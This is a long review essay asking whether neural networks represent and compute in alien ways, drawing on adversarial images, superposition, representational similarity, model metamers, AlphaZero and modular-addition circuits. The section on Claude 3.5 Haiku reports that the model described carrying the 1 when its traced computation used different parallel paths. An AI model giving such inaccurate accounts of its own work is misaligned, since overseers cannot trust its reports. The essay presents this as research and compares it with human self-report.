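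The 100 features in this calculation don't have to be strange. They could be fur, whiskers, grass and wheels. A network with entirely human concepts could still classify a panda as a gibbon if it had packed the features too tightly.

Gorton and Lewis, of the AI company Goodfire, first tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then try to restore them. Such a network stores more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the interference between features.

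Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. This should be harder when many features overlap. The autoencoder worked better on versions of ResNet18 that had undergone adversarial training, which suggests that these had less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by nudging many features at once, but a simpler attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness followed, so here they have evidence for only one direction of the link.

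Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made the account more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. On an artificial task, a network with enough room to keep its features apart resisted all 1,000 attacks. In networks with too little room, the attacks closely followed the direction predicted by the overlaps between features. When the features in the data were unrelated, each network arranged them in its own way, and attacks on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. This rose to 98% when the features were strongly correlated and the networks arranged them almost identically.

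Stevinson and colleagues got more mixed results for image classifiers. When they made a network represent the ten CIFAR-10 categories with only two activations, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten activations, the correlation was 0.16. The two-activation network was also less accurate, at 59% instead of 89%. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial images, and allow for other causes.

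These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Bugs and useful features can each explain some adversarial images. Interference also resembles the artefacts that Buckner describes, because it results from the interaction between a storage method and a particular kind of data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that an attacker could easily overwhelm. At every setting tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to store and so less overlap. The result is neat but not very surprising, since Elimadi designed the weak features to be easy to attack. Nobody has repeated it in a real classifier.

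Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network relies on a pattern in the picture that a tiny change can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Only the first view implies that the network recognizes cats by something people overlook.

### Showing the images to people

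If adversarial images also worked on people, they would be much weaker evidence of non-human perception. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested such images on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed each image to fool ten networks, because such images are more likely to fool an observer they weren't designed for. They also put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate the human eye, which sees sharply only in the centre. The changes to the images were fairly large (ε = 32) and visible to people.

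Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and people then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it to the picture, which made the picture just as noisy but had almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the real adversarial images than with the control. In another test, neither label was right. People might see an aeroplane altered to make networks label it "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures unclear. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the adversarial images correctly.

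Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, whether or not the photograph contained one. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people picked the version that the networks scored as more cat-like about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect grew with ε.

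Zhou and Firestone gave people images that seem to show nothing, along with altered digits and photographs, and asked them to guess which label a machine had given each one. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one for 48 of the nonsense patterns, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance. When they were simply asked "What is this?", 90% did. This fits Firestone's suspicion that forcing people to use a machine's labels makes their answers more alike.

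Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the 88% is the share of people who agreed with the machine, and that matching it on 2 of the 48 images was enough to count as agreeing. By this method, even blindfolded people would have scored about 45% agreement. The average person matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 people matched it on half of them.

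Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments in which they varied the labels people could choose from. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano. People often choose "volcano" too if the other options are random, but they have little reason to if the options include a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such images, people matched the network's label 50% of the time with random options. With options that shared the image's obvious features, they matched it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network had classified the images with over 99% confidence, from 1,000 possible labels. On a new set of images that looked like television static, people did no better than chance.

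People and networks therefore respond to some of the same subtle patterns, but networks respond much more strongly. In the brief-viewing experiment, people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, according to Dujmović and colleagues. The same attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to build them. In Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side test, people picked the predicted version perhaps 55 times out of 100, while a network under attack would pick it nearly every time.

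Part of this gap may come from unequal access. Attackers can read every weight in a network but cannot do the same with a brain, so people have only faced attacks designed for machines. The two extra networks also faced attacks designed for other networks, but they were much more similar to the target than people are. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to attacking a brain, in which researchers trained a network to imitate face-detecting neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The pictures influenced both monkeys and people as predicted, although the changes were easy to see. People may be more vulnerable than existing experiments suggest, but nobody has found a change as subtle as the one to the panda image that reliably fools someone with time to look.

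### What follows for representations and goals

These classifiers do seem alien in one respect, the weight they give to patterns that people barely register. When people have time to look, such patterns hardly ever stop them from recognizing an obvious panda. Dujmović and colleagues also found that people agreed with one another about adversarial images more than they agreed with networks, which is the comparison needed to support a claim of alienness.

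Saying that a network has an alien concept of a panda is a stronger claim. If the network relies on fine patterns that predict pandas but that people never use, it does represent pandas in a non-human way. If it instead has ordinary features that interfere with one another, its storage is unusual but its concepts may not be. Researchers could find out by identifying the features that an attack activates. Familiar features, such as fur and leaves, would support the interference explanation. Features that nobody can name, but that also help the network recognise pandas in unaltered photographs, would support the explanation that it relies on non-human patterns.

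Whichever is true, the finding does not extend to every machine. Adversarial training makes networks of the same design much more resistant. Most of the networks in the human experiments were convolutional classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so current chat models would have to be tested separately.

Adversarial images on their own reveal nothing about a system's goals. An image classifier only produces a label. It doesn't try another method when the first one fails, so it isn't pursuing a goal. Even when a system does act, a misread image tells us little about its goals. A self-driving car that drives past a stop sign altered with stickers may still have the goal of obeying every sign it detects, just like a driver who misreads one. To learn about the car's goal, we would have to test whether it stops when the stickers are removed.

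## Evidence for alien representations

An adversarial image shows that a network reacts to patterns people barely notice. To find out whether the network represents a panda differently from the way people do, researchers have to compare internal states. This is difficult because a network layer may have 4,096 activations and a brain scan 10,000 measurements, and nothing links activation 17 to a particular spot in the brain. Even in two networks of the same design, activation 17 usually represents something different if they were trained from different random weights.

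### Comparing distances

The usual solution is to ignore the individual units and compare distances. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities share no streets and differ greatly in size, but we can still check whether both have a station that is closer to the town hall than to the airport.

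Representational similarity analysis does the same with internal states. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that it describes a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of items. Suppose three systems each respond to a cat, a dog and a car with a list of numbers, and researchers calculate how far apart the lists are. With invented numbers, the distances might be:

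| Pair | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| cat and car | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| dog and car | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The distances in A and B have a correlation of 0.99, although B's are about half as large. C puts the cat next to the car, perhaps because both are black, so its distances have a correlation of −0.26 with A's. Three distances are far too few for a real study, but 100 items give 4,950.

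The method doesn't require matching units, so it works even across species. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare brain scans of people with single-cell recordings from monkeys while both looked at pictures of living and lifeless things.

Two systems can get a high similarity score for different reasons. System A might put the cat near the dog because both are animals, and system B because both have fur. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, note that the method doesn't show which features a system uses to solve a task. It also can't reveal a distinction that only the machine makes if the chosen items don't differ in that respect. The distances themselves can be wrong. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure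 or task structure?*, found that the dominant way of estimating brain activity from scans introduces spurious structure into the distances.

### Are models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data and for different tasks, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the training data.

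To compare two models, Huh and colleagues mainly count how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks resembled one another more. The researchers then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models.

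They also offer a theoretical reason. Consider a network that learns to tell things that occur together from random pairs. In an idealised world, the similarity it assigns to *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

If dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, whether the network is trained on images or text. The derivation assumes that every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, so that neither loses information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made image and text models match better.

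People presumably learn from what occurs together too, so the same pressure should make machines more like us. Colours fit this idea. Huh and colleagues worked out distances between colours in two ways, from how often they occur together in photographs and from language models, and both roughly matched human perception. But they concede that developers often try to imitate people and tend to use similar hardware, which could make systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

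The match between language and vision models was also far from complete, at 0.16 out of 1. On average, 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. With about 1,000 items, chance would produce about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence between models came from the way it was measured. Besides comparing nearest neighbours, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. This score rises with the number of activations in a layer, even for unrelated data. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances at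 a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the entire search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, the correction reduces an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 to 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances, which they call the Aristotelian Representation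 Hypothesis.

Others soon disputed the conclusion. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected each model's items with the shortest possible network of links. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggested that the overall arrangement also converges if the distances are not required to match. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also showed that correcting a maximum over layers can itself destroy a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

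Even about neighbours, vision and language models agree less as the collection of items grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used collections of up to 15 million captioned pictures. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be the only other dog, and both kinds of model find it. In a huge one, each kind finds a better match, but often a different one. Shi and colleagues say this is at least partly because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when there are more items. The models therefore agree much more about rough groupings than about fine distinctions.

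None of this is directly about people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained models could converge on a distinction that no human can adequately describe.

### Human-like concepts in language models

The comparison with people has gone further for language models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, the open model LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers then compared the internal states that the descriptions produced. Among 67 models, those that did better at the task arranged the concepts more like one another.

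The distances also matched human judgements. LLaMA3-70B's distances had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for a standard set of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the distances predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The people saw pictures of the objects, so the agreement didn't depend on them and the model receiving the same words.

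Most comparisons of language models with the brain have covered its language areas. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked beyond these areas in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They used scans of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, each presented as a sentence, as a picture and in a cloud of related words. Some parts of the brain responded to a concept in much the same way in all three cases. The 15 models tested predicted activity better in these parts than in others, even where the brain responded only weakly to language.

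These findings make it unlikely that language models organise everyday concepts in a thoroughly alien way. They can't rule out that models also draw distinctions people don't, because people chose all the concepts. They also don't show that the models use the measured distances to produce their answers, although models whose arrangement of concepts resembled LLaMA3-70B's did better on a range of reasoning tests.

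### Images that only a network confuses

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, and used them to discover that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations in one layer almost exactly matched those for a photograph. Later layers then matched too, so if the photograph showed an elephant, the network labelled both images "elephant". People, however, see the two images as different. Adversarial images have the reverse effect, because the alteration changes the network's response but people don't notice it.

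Groups of about 20 people sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They did little better than the 6% expected from guessing on those made from the last layers of the ten standard vision networks, and many of these images looked like static. Results were similar for two networks that recognised spoken words, vision networks that had learned without labels, and networks trained on restyled images to go by shape. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

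These images are extremely unfamiliar, and ordinary training never penalizes a network for mistaking static for an elephant. That may explain why the networks respond differently from people, but the difference is still real. The people hadn't seen such images before either, and they didn't see elephants in them. The networks ignore differences that matter to human recognition.

But other networks usually couldn't recognise the metamers either. Their accuracy closely tracked people's, which suggests that each network has its own blind spots. The metamers are therefore good evidence that a given network differs from us, but not that machines share a non-human way of seeing.

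Each person may also have private blind spots. If someone could make metamers for your visual system, they might look like static to me. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this, because nobody can read a brain's internal states as completely as a network's. They reply that some changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' blind spots, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. This makes it plausible that people have fewer, but it doesn't measure people's blind spots directly.

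*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) takes a step towards measuring a person's metamers, which are different images that the person can't tell apart. Its program gradually changes a photograph in directions chosen with the help of a network. After each change, the person says which of two images matches a third, and the program uses the answers to find the point at which the person starts to notice a difference. Researchers could test whether one person's metamers also look the same to other people. However, the method only explores images close to the photograph, so it would miss a very different image, such as a patch of static that someone's brain treats as an elephant.

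### Networks that agree with each other but not with monkeys

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but Qian and colleagues found that it did not make networks more like the visual cortex of two macaques. Researchers had recorded about 100 neurons in each animal while the monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures of things such as cars, faces and fruit.

For each pair of categories, Qian and colleagues calculated the combination of neurons, or of network activations, that best separated the two. This gave every picture a score for how car-like or face-like the response to it was. Two observers are similar by this measure if the same cars are clear cases for both and the same cars are borderline. Unlike representational similarity analysis, this measure excludes anything that doesn't help with the classification.

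The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between monkeys and networks averaged 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another despite differences in design, so they seem to share a solution that differs from the monkeys'. Among the ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys, which counts against the idea that greater ability leads brains and machines to the same representation.

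This is better evidence for a shared non-primate representation than the metamers are, but it has limits. Two monkeys allow only one comparison, so we can't tell how widely monkeys differ. The adversarially trained networks were also trained in similar ways, which may be why they agreed. A monkey may also care less about the difference between a car and a table than a person does.

The result is consistent with the one about metamers, because a network could stop classifying static as an elephant and still differ from a monkey in which elephants it ranks as typical.

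### Distinctions without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues call a representation that matches no human concept a xeno-representation. One hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that doesn't end as expected, and a late exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. We might call these "overturned expectations", but the model might be following a more specific rule that this phrase only roughly describes.

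Pierucci and colleagues think research methods may have hidden such features. Researchers usually start with a concept they already have, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for it inside the model, so they find familiar things. The criticism is fair, but a model trained on human writing would probably contain many familiar distinctions anyway, so finding them is weak evidence about what else the model contains.

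They argue formally that such features can exist by comparing the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. Each way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups defines a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings fit in a single infinite list. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every way of dividing an infinite set into two groups. So if a network has infinitely many possible states, some of its properties have no description.

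Real networks have only finitely many states, so every property has a description, but it may be extremely long. Ten activations that are each either on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Each way of dividing those states into two groups is a property, and there are 2^1,024 of them, or about 10^308. There are only about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of these properties has a description that short.

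The argument is sound, but it applies equally to ten neurons or ten light switches. Every brain has an immense number of properties that nobody can put into words, and this doesn't make us alien to ourselves. The argument removes a reason to think that trained models couldn't use such properties, but, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

It is useful to separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find an internal pattern, measure when it is active and predict what happens when they change it, without knowing what it stands for. Similarly, astronomers knew the position and period of the first pulsar before they knew what it was.

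Pierucci and colleagues propose first looking for patterns that recur across different prompts. Researchers would then strengthen each pattern, or replace it with a suitable reference value, and see how the output changes. The effect should differ from that of random changes of the same size and hold up on new data, but it doesn't have to make sense to anyone. For example, the first and fifteenth words of the output might both contain the letter *a* more often. Testing how each pattern affects the output matters because Menon and colleagues had earlier found features that seemed meaningful but hardly affected a model's computation.

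A pattern that meets the other criteria would count as a candidate alien representation if the available interpretation methods give only a weak or unstable account of it. This last criterion is the least convincing, because the methods may be bad. Superposition could also make several ordinary features look like one inexplicable feature. Trying to teach people a distinction is a better way to find out whether they can grasp it.

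### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that people seemed to lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

Researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations, and searched for directions that involved few activations and fitted the program's plans. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if the concept could be taught to another AI system that didn't yet have it. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

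In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the kingside. AlphaZero instead made a quiet queen move to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters chose its moves more often. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

A machine can have a concept that no person has but that people can still learn. Many of AlphaZero's concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles. Pierucci and colleagues wouldn't call such concepts alien, any more than they would the concept of a mermaid, which combines a woman and a fish in a new way but is easy to understand.

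The study doesn't measure how common teachable concepts are, because Schut and colleagues had removed those that the other AI system couldn't learn. The players were also exceptional, and they could have chosen the right move more often without learning the same concept. A player might just have learned to consider quiet moves for longer.

### A test of teachability

Together, these studies suggest three criteria for good evidence of an alien representation. The model must use the representation, so that changing it alters the output in a specific way. The representation should recur in independently trained models. And people should be unable to learn it, even with good teaching.

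Testing whether a distinction recurs across models separates distinctions that are useful to many machines from accidents of one network's training, such as the model-specific blind spots that metamers reveal. The models should differ in design and training, as in Buckner's triangulation.

People may fail to learn a representation because it was taught poorly, so the experiment needs controls. Researchers could give the same examples to a network that lacks the representation. If the network learns it and people don't, the examples contained enough information. Researchers could also teach people an equally complicated ordinary concept in the same way, to check whether they failed because of boredom or limited memory. For non-robust features in images, researchers would first have to make the pattern strong enough to see, or they would only be testing eyesight.

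No representation described here has passed the whole test. The adversarially trained networks agreed with one another, but Qian and colleagues didn't isolate the features responsible, so there is nothing yet to teach people. AlphaZero's concepts were new to people, but the grandmasters made progress with them.

Schut and colleagues already applied one of the controls by checking that another AI system could learn each concept. Repeating the experiment with more concepts and more players could show whether there are concepts that the other system learns easily but no player can pick up. Any such concepts that also turned up in chess programs with a different design would be the strongest candidates so far for alien representations.

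## Evidence for alien algorithms

A machine could have ordinary human concepts and still follow an alien algorithm. Addition is a good first case because researchers have worked out the steps some trained networks use, and most people know at least one way to add by hand.

### Adding by rotation

Small networks trained on clock arithmetic first memorise sums and later develop a general method of adding. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out this method for a small transformer that adds modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network was trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers but eventually got nearly all the others right.

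The network represents numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

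sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 210° and 240°, the first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the coordinates of 90°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the total. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 are only 30° away and score nearly as high, at 0.87. The network therefore uses several clocks at once, each with a different angle for an hour. On a second clock, where an hour is 150°, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both clocks, 3 has 2 points, 2 and 4 have 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, have 1.

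The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five such clocks. When they removed the clocks' five frequencies from its computation, its accuracy fell to chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, it performed slightly better than before. This is good evidence that the network uses the clocks and that they aren't just a pattern in its numbers.

It is less clear whether the method is alien. People use the same basic idea when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1, but they don't do it by multiplying cosines on five clocks.

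### One task, several methods

Similar networks don't all seem to add the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much they could use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Networks with strong attention appeared to use the method described above, which the researchers call the Clock, while those with weak attention used another, the Pizza.

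A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between two of them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at an angle of 225° and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have their midpoints on this one line, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding the slice of a pizza that a topping is on.

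This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles, with different pairs opposite each other on each. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% when it had three.

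Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and deeper networks did so less often. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the rest add. So networks may have no single way of doing even this simple task.

Others think the differences are superficial. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the earlier study and found almost the same internal arrangement in both, the flat disc of midpoints that was supposed to be typical of the Pizza. They found the same arrangement in hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If they are right, even the best-known description of a network's algorithm needs some correction.

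*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a single scheme behind all these networks. It resembles a puzzle about remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first clue allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The networks combine vaguer clues in a similar way. Each clock narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every group. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent support for each other.

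McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that search a maze by the same plan but store information in different formats. Whether the programs use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, and so does whether a network uses the same algorithm as a person. "Combining several partial clues" is vague enough to fit a network, a detective and someone doing a crossword, while in a detailed enough description, probably no two people add in the same way. Anyone who calls an algorithm alien therefore has to choose a level of detail and compare people with one another at that level too.

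A method can also look stranger than it is because researchers used the wrong tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly all possible frequencies at once, in no recognisable order. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the disorder came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition, and a suitable tool shows that the networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. This matches the usual calculation, because 2 times 4 is 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. Engineers multiplied with slide rules on the same principle for centuries.

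### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The networks discussed so far did only arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small general-purpose language model, uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets roughly 92. The other computes the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

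When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also examined its internal activity for this conversation and found the same two paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

The analysis captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and Anthropic warns that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Haiku might therefore also be doing things the researchers missed, perhaps even some carrying.

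Studies of other models describe their addition differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models, which sounds more like the columns taught in school. Subhash's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that models place numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them with a form of the Clock. These descriptions may be partly compatible, because a helix could supply both of Haiku's paths. A number's position around the coil can repeat every ten numbers, as last digits do, while its position along the coil shows roughly how large it is. The design of transformers doesn't rule out the school method either, since *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add in columns and carry.

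### How people add

The school method is only one of many that people use. *Materials count* lists four that are common among children. To add 4 and 3, a child may count out 4, count out 3, and then count them all from 1 to 7. A child may also start from 4 and count "5, 6, 7", or remember the answer. For 4 plus 7, some children make 10 from 4 and 6 and then add 1.

The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children usually have several methods at a time and choose between them, rather than replacing each method with a better one as they grow up. As they get older, they pick up new methods, use the more advanced ones more often and get better at choosing. His account is called overlapping waves theory, and *Spatial–Numerical Magnitude Estimation Mediates Early Sex Differences* applies it to arithmetic. The choice depends on the problem as well as the child's age. For a subtraction like 78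 − 5, *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* found that fifth-graders more often remembered the answer, while third-graders more often used the written method from school.

Training can give people methods that most never learn. Skilled users of the mental abacus picture an abacus and move its beads in their imagination, often twitching their fingers as they do. They can add long columns of numbers faster than most people can write them down.

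Against this background, Haiku's method looks less exotic. Schoolchildren memorise the same table of last digits. Someone taking a multiple-choice test might well estimate the sum, check the last digit and pick the only option that fits. Most people would probably do these steps one after the other, though, and few would use this method if they had to produce the answer themselves. But this is a guess, because we can't observe most of what goes on in our heads when an answer just comes to us.

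Being wrong about one's own method is not unusual either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with generally accepted ideas about why someone would act that way. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Haiku's story about carrying the 1.

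Children also misreport how they add. Under the rule in *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use*, if a child visibly counted on their fingers but then claimed to have just known the answer, the experimenters recorded what they had seen and ignored the claim. A human-like system is therefore also quite likely to misreport how it adds, so a mistaken report is hardly evidence of an alien one. It does show that we shouldn't rely on a model's own description to find out which algorithm it uses.

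### The missing half of the comparison

Researchers can trace much of Haiku's addition from one internal state to the next. Brain scans show which regions are active when a person does arithmetic, but nobody can explain how groups of neurons get from 36 and 59 to 95. Any comparison between the two therefore has to rely on indirect evidence of how people add.

One of these signs is what people say about their methods, and studies of children rely on it more than one might expect. In *Effect of Finger Gnosis on Young Chinese Children's Addition Skills*, the experimenter watched for moving lips and fingers and, if neither moved, asked the child how they had found the answer. If the child said they "just knew" and had answered fairly quickly, the experimenter attributed the answer to memory. By that standard, Haiku would have been classified as using the school method.

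Error patterns are better in this respect because they don't depend on anyone's insight into their own mind. But different methods can lead to the same error. A person who forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 plus 59, and so will a system like Haiku if its last digit is right and its estimate is too low. You would need to look at many sums to tell the two methods apart. A forgotten carry always makes the total ten too low, and it can happen only where there is something to carry. A bad estimate can also make the total too high, and can affect a sum like 31 plus 52. Error consistency would miss the direction of the errors, since it records only which items a system gets wrong.

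If a system makes no errors, we have no errors to compare. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks were both perfectly accurate. A difference in errors appeared only after the researchers removed all but one circle, when the Pizza network failed for numbers a certain distance apart and the Clock network did not. Researchers can damage a network on purpose to see how it fails. In people, they can disturb activity in part of the brain with electrical or magnetic stimulation, or study patients with brain injuries, but both methods are much cruder.

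Another sign is how effort grows with the size of the problem. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-graders adding two numbers took about 0.4 seconds longer for each unit increase in the smaller number, as we would expect if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only about 0.02 seconds longer per unit, and nobody counts that fast. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer but count in about 5% of cases, which would give the right average (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). The same times also fit the view of other psychologists, who think adults hardly count at all and take longer over large sums because they have practised them less.

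Averages can also suggest a method that people mostly don't use. In 1987 Siegler showed that children's average times on addition problems matched the times expected from counting up from the larger number very well, even though the children reported using that method on only about a third of the problems.

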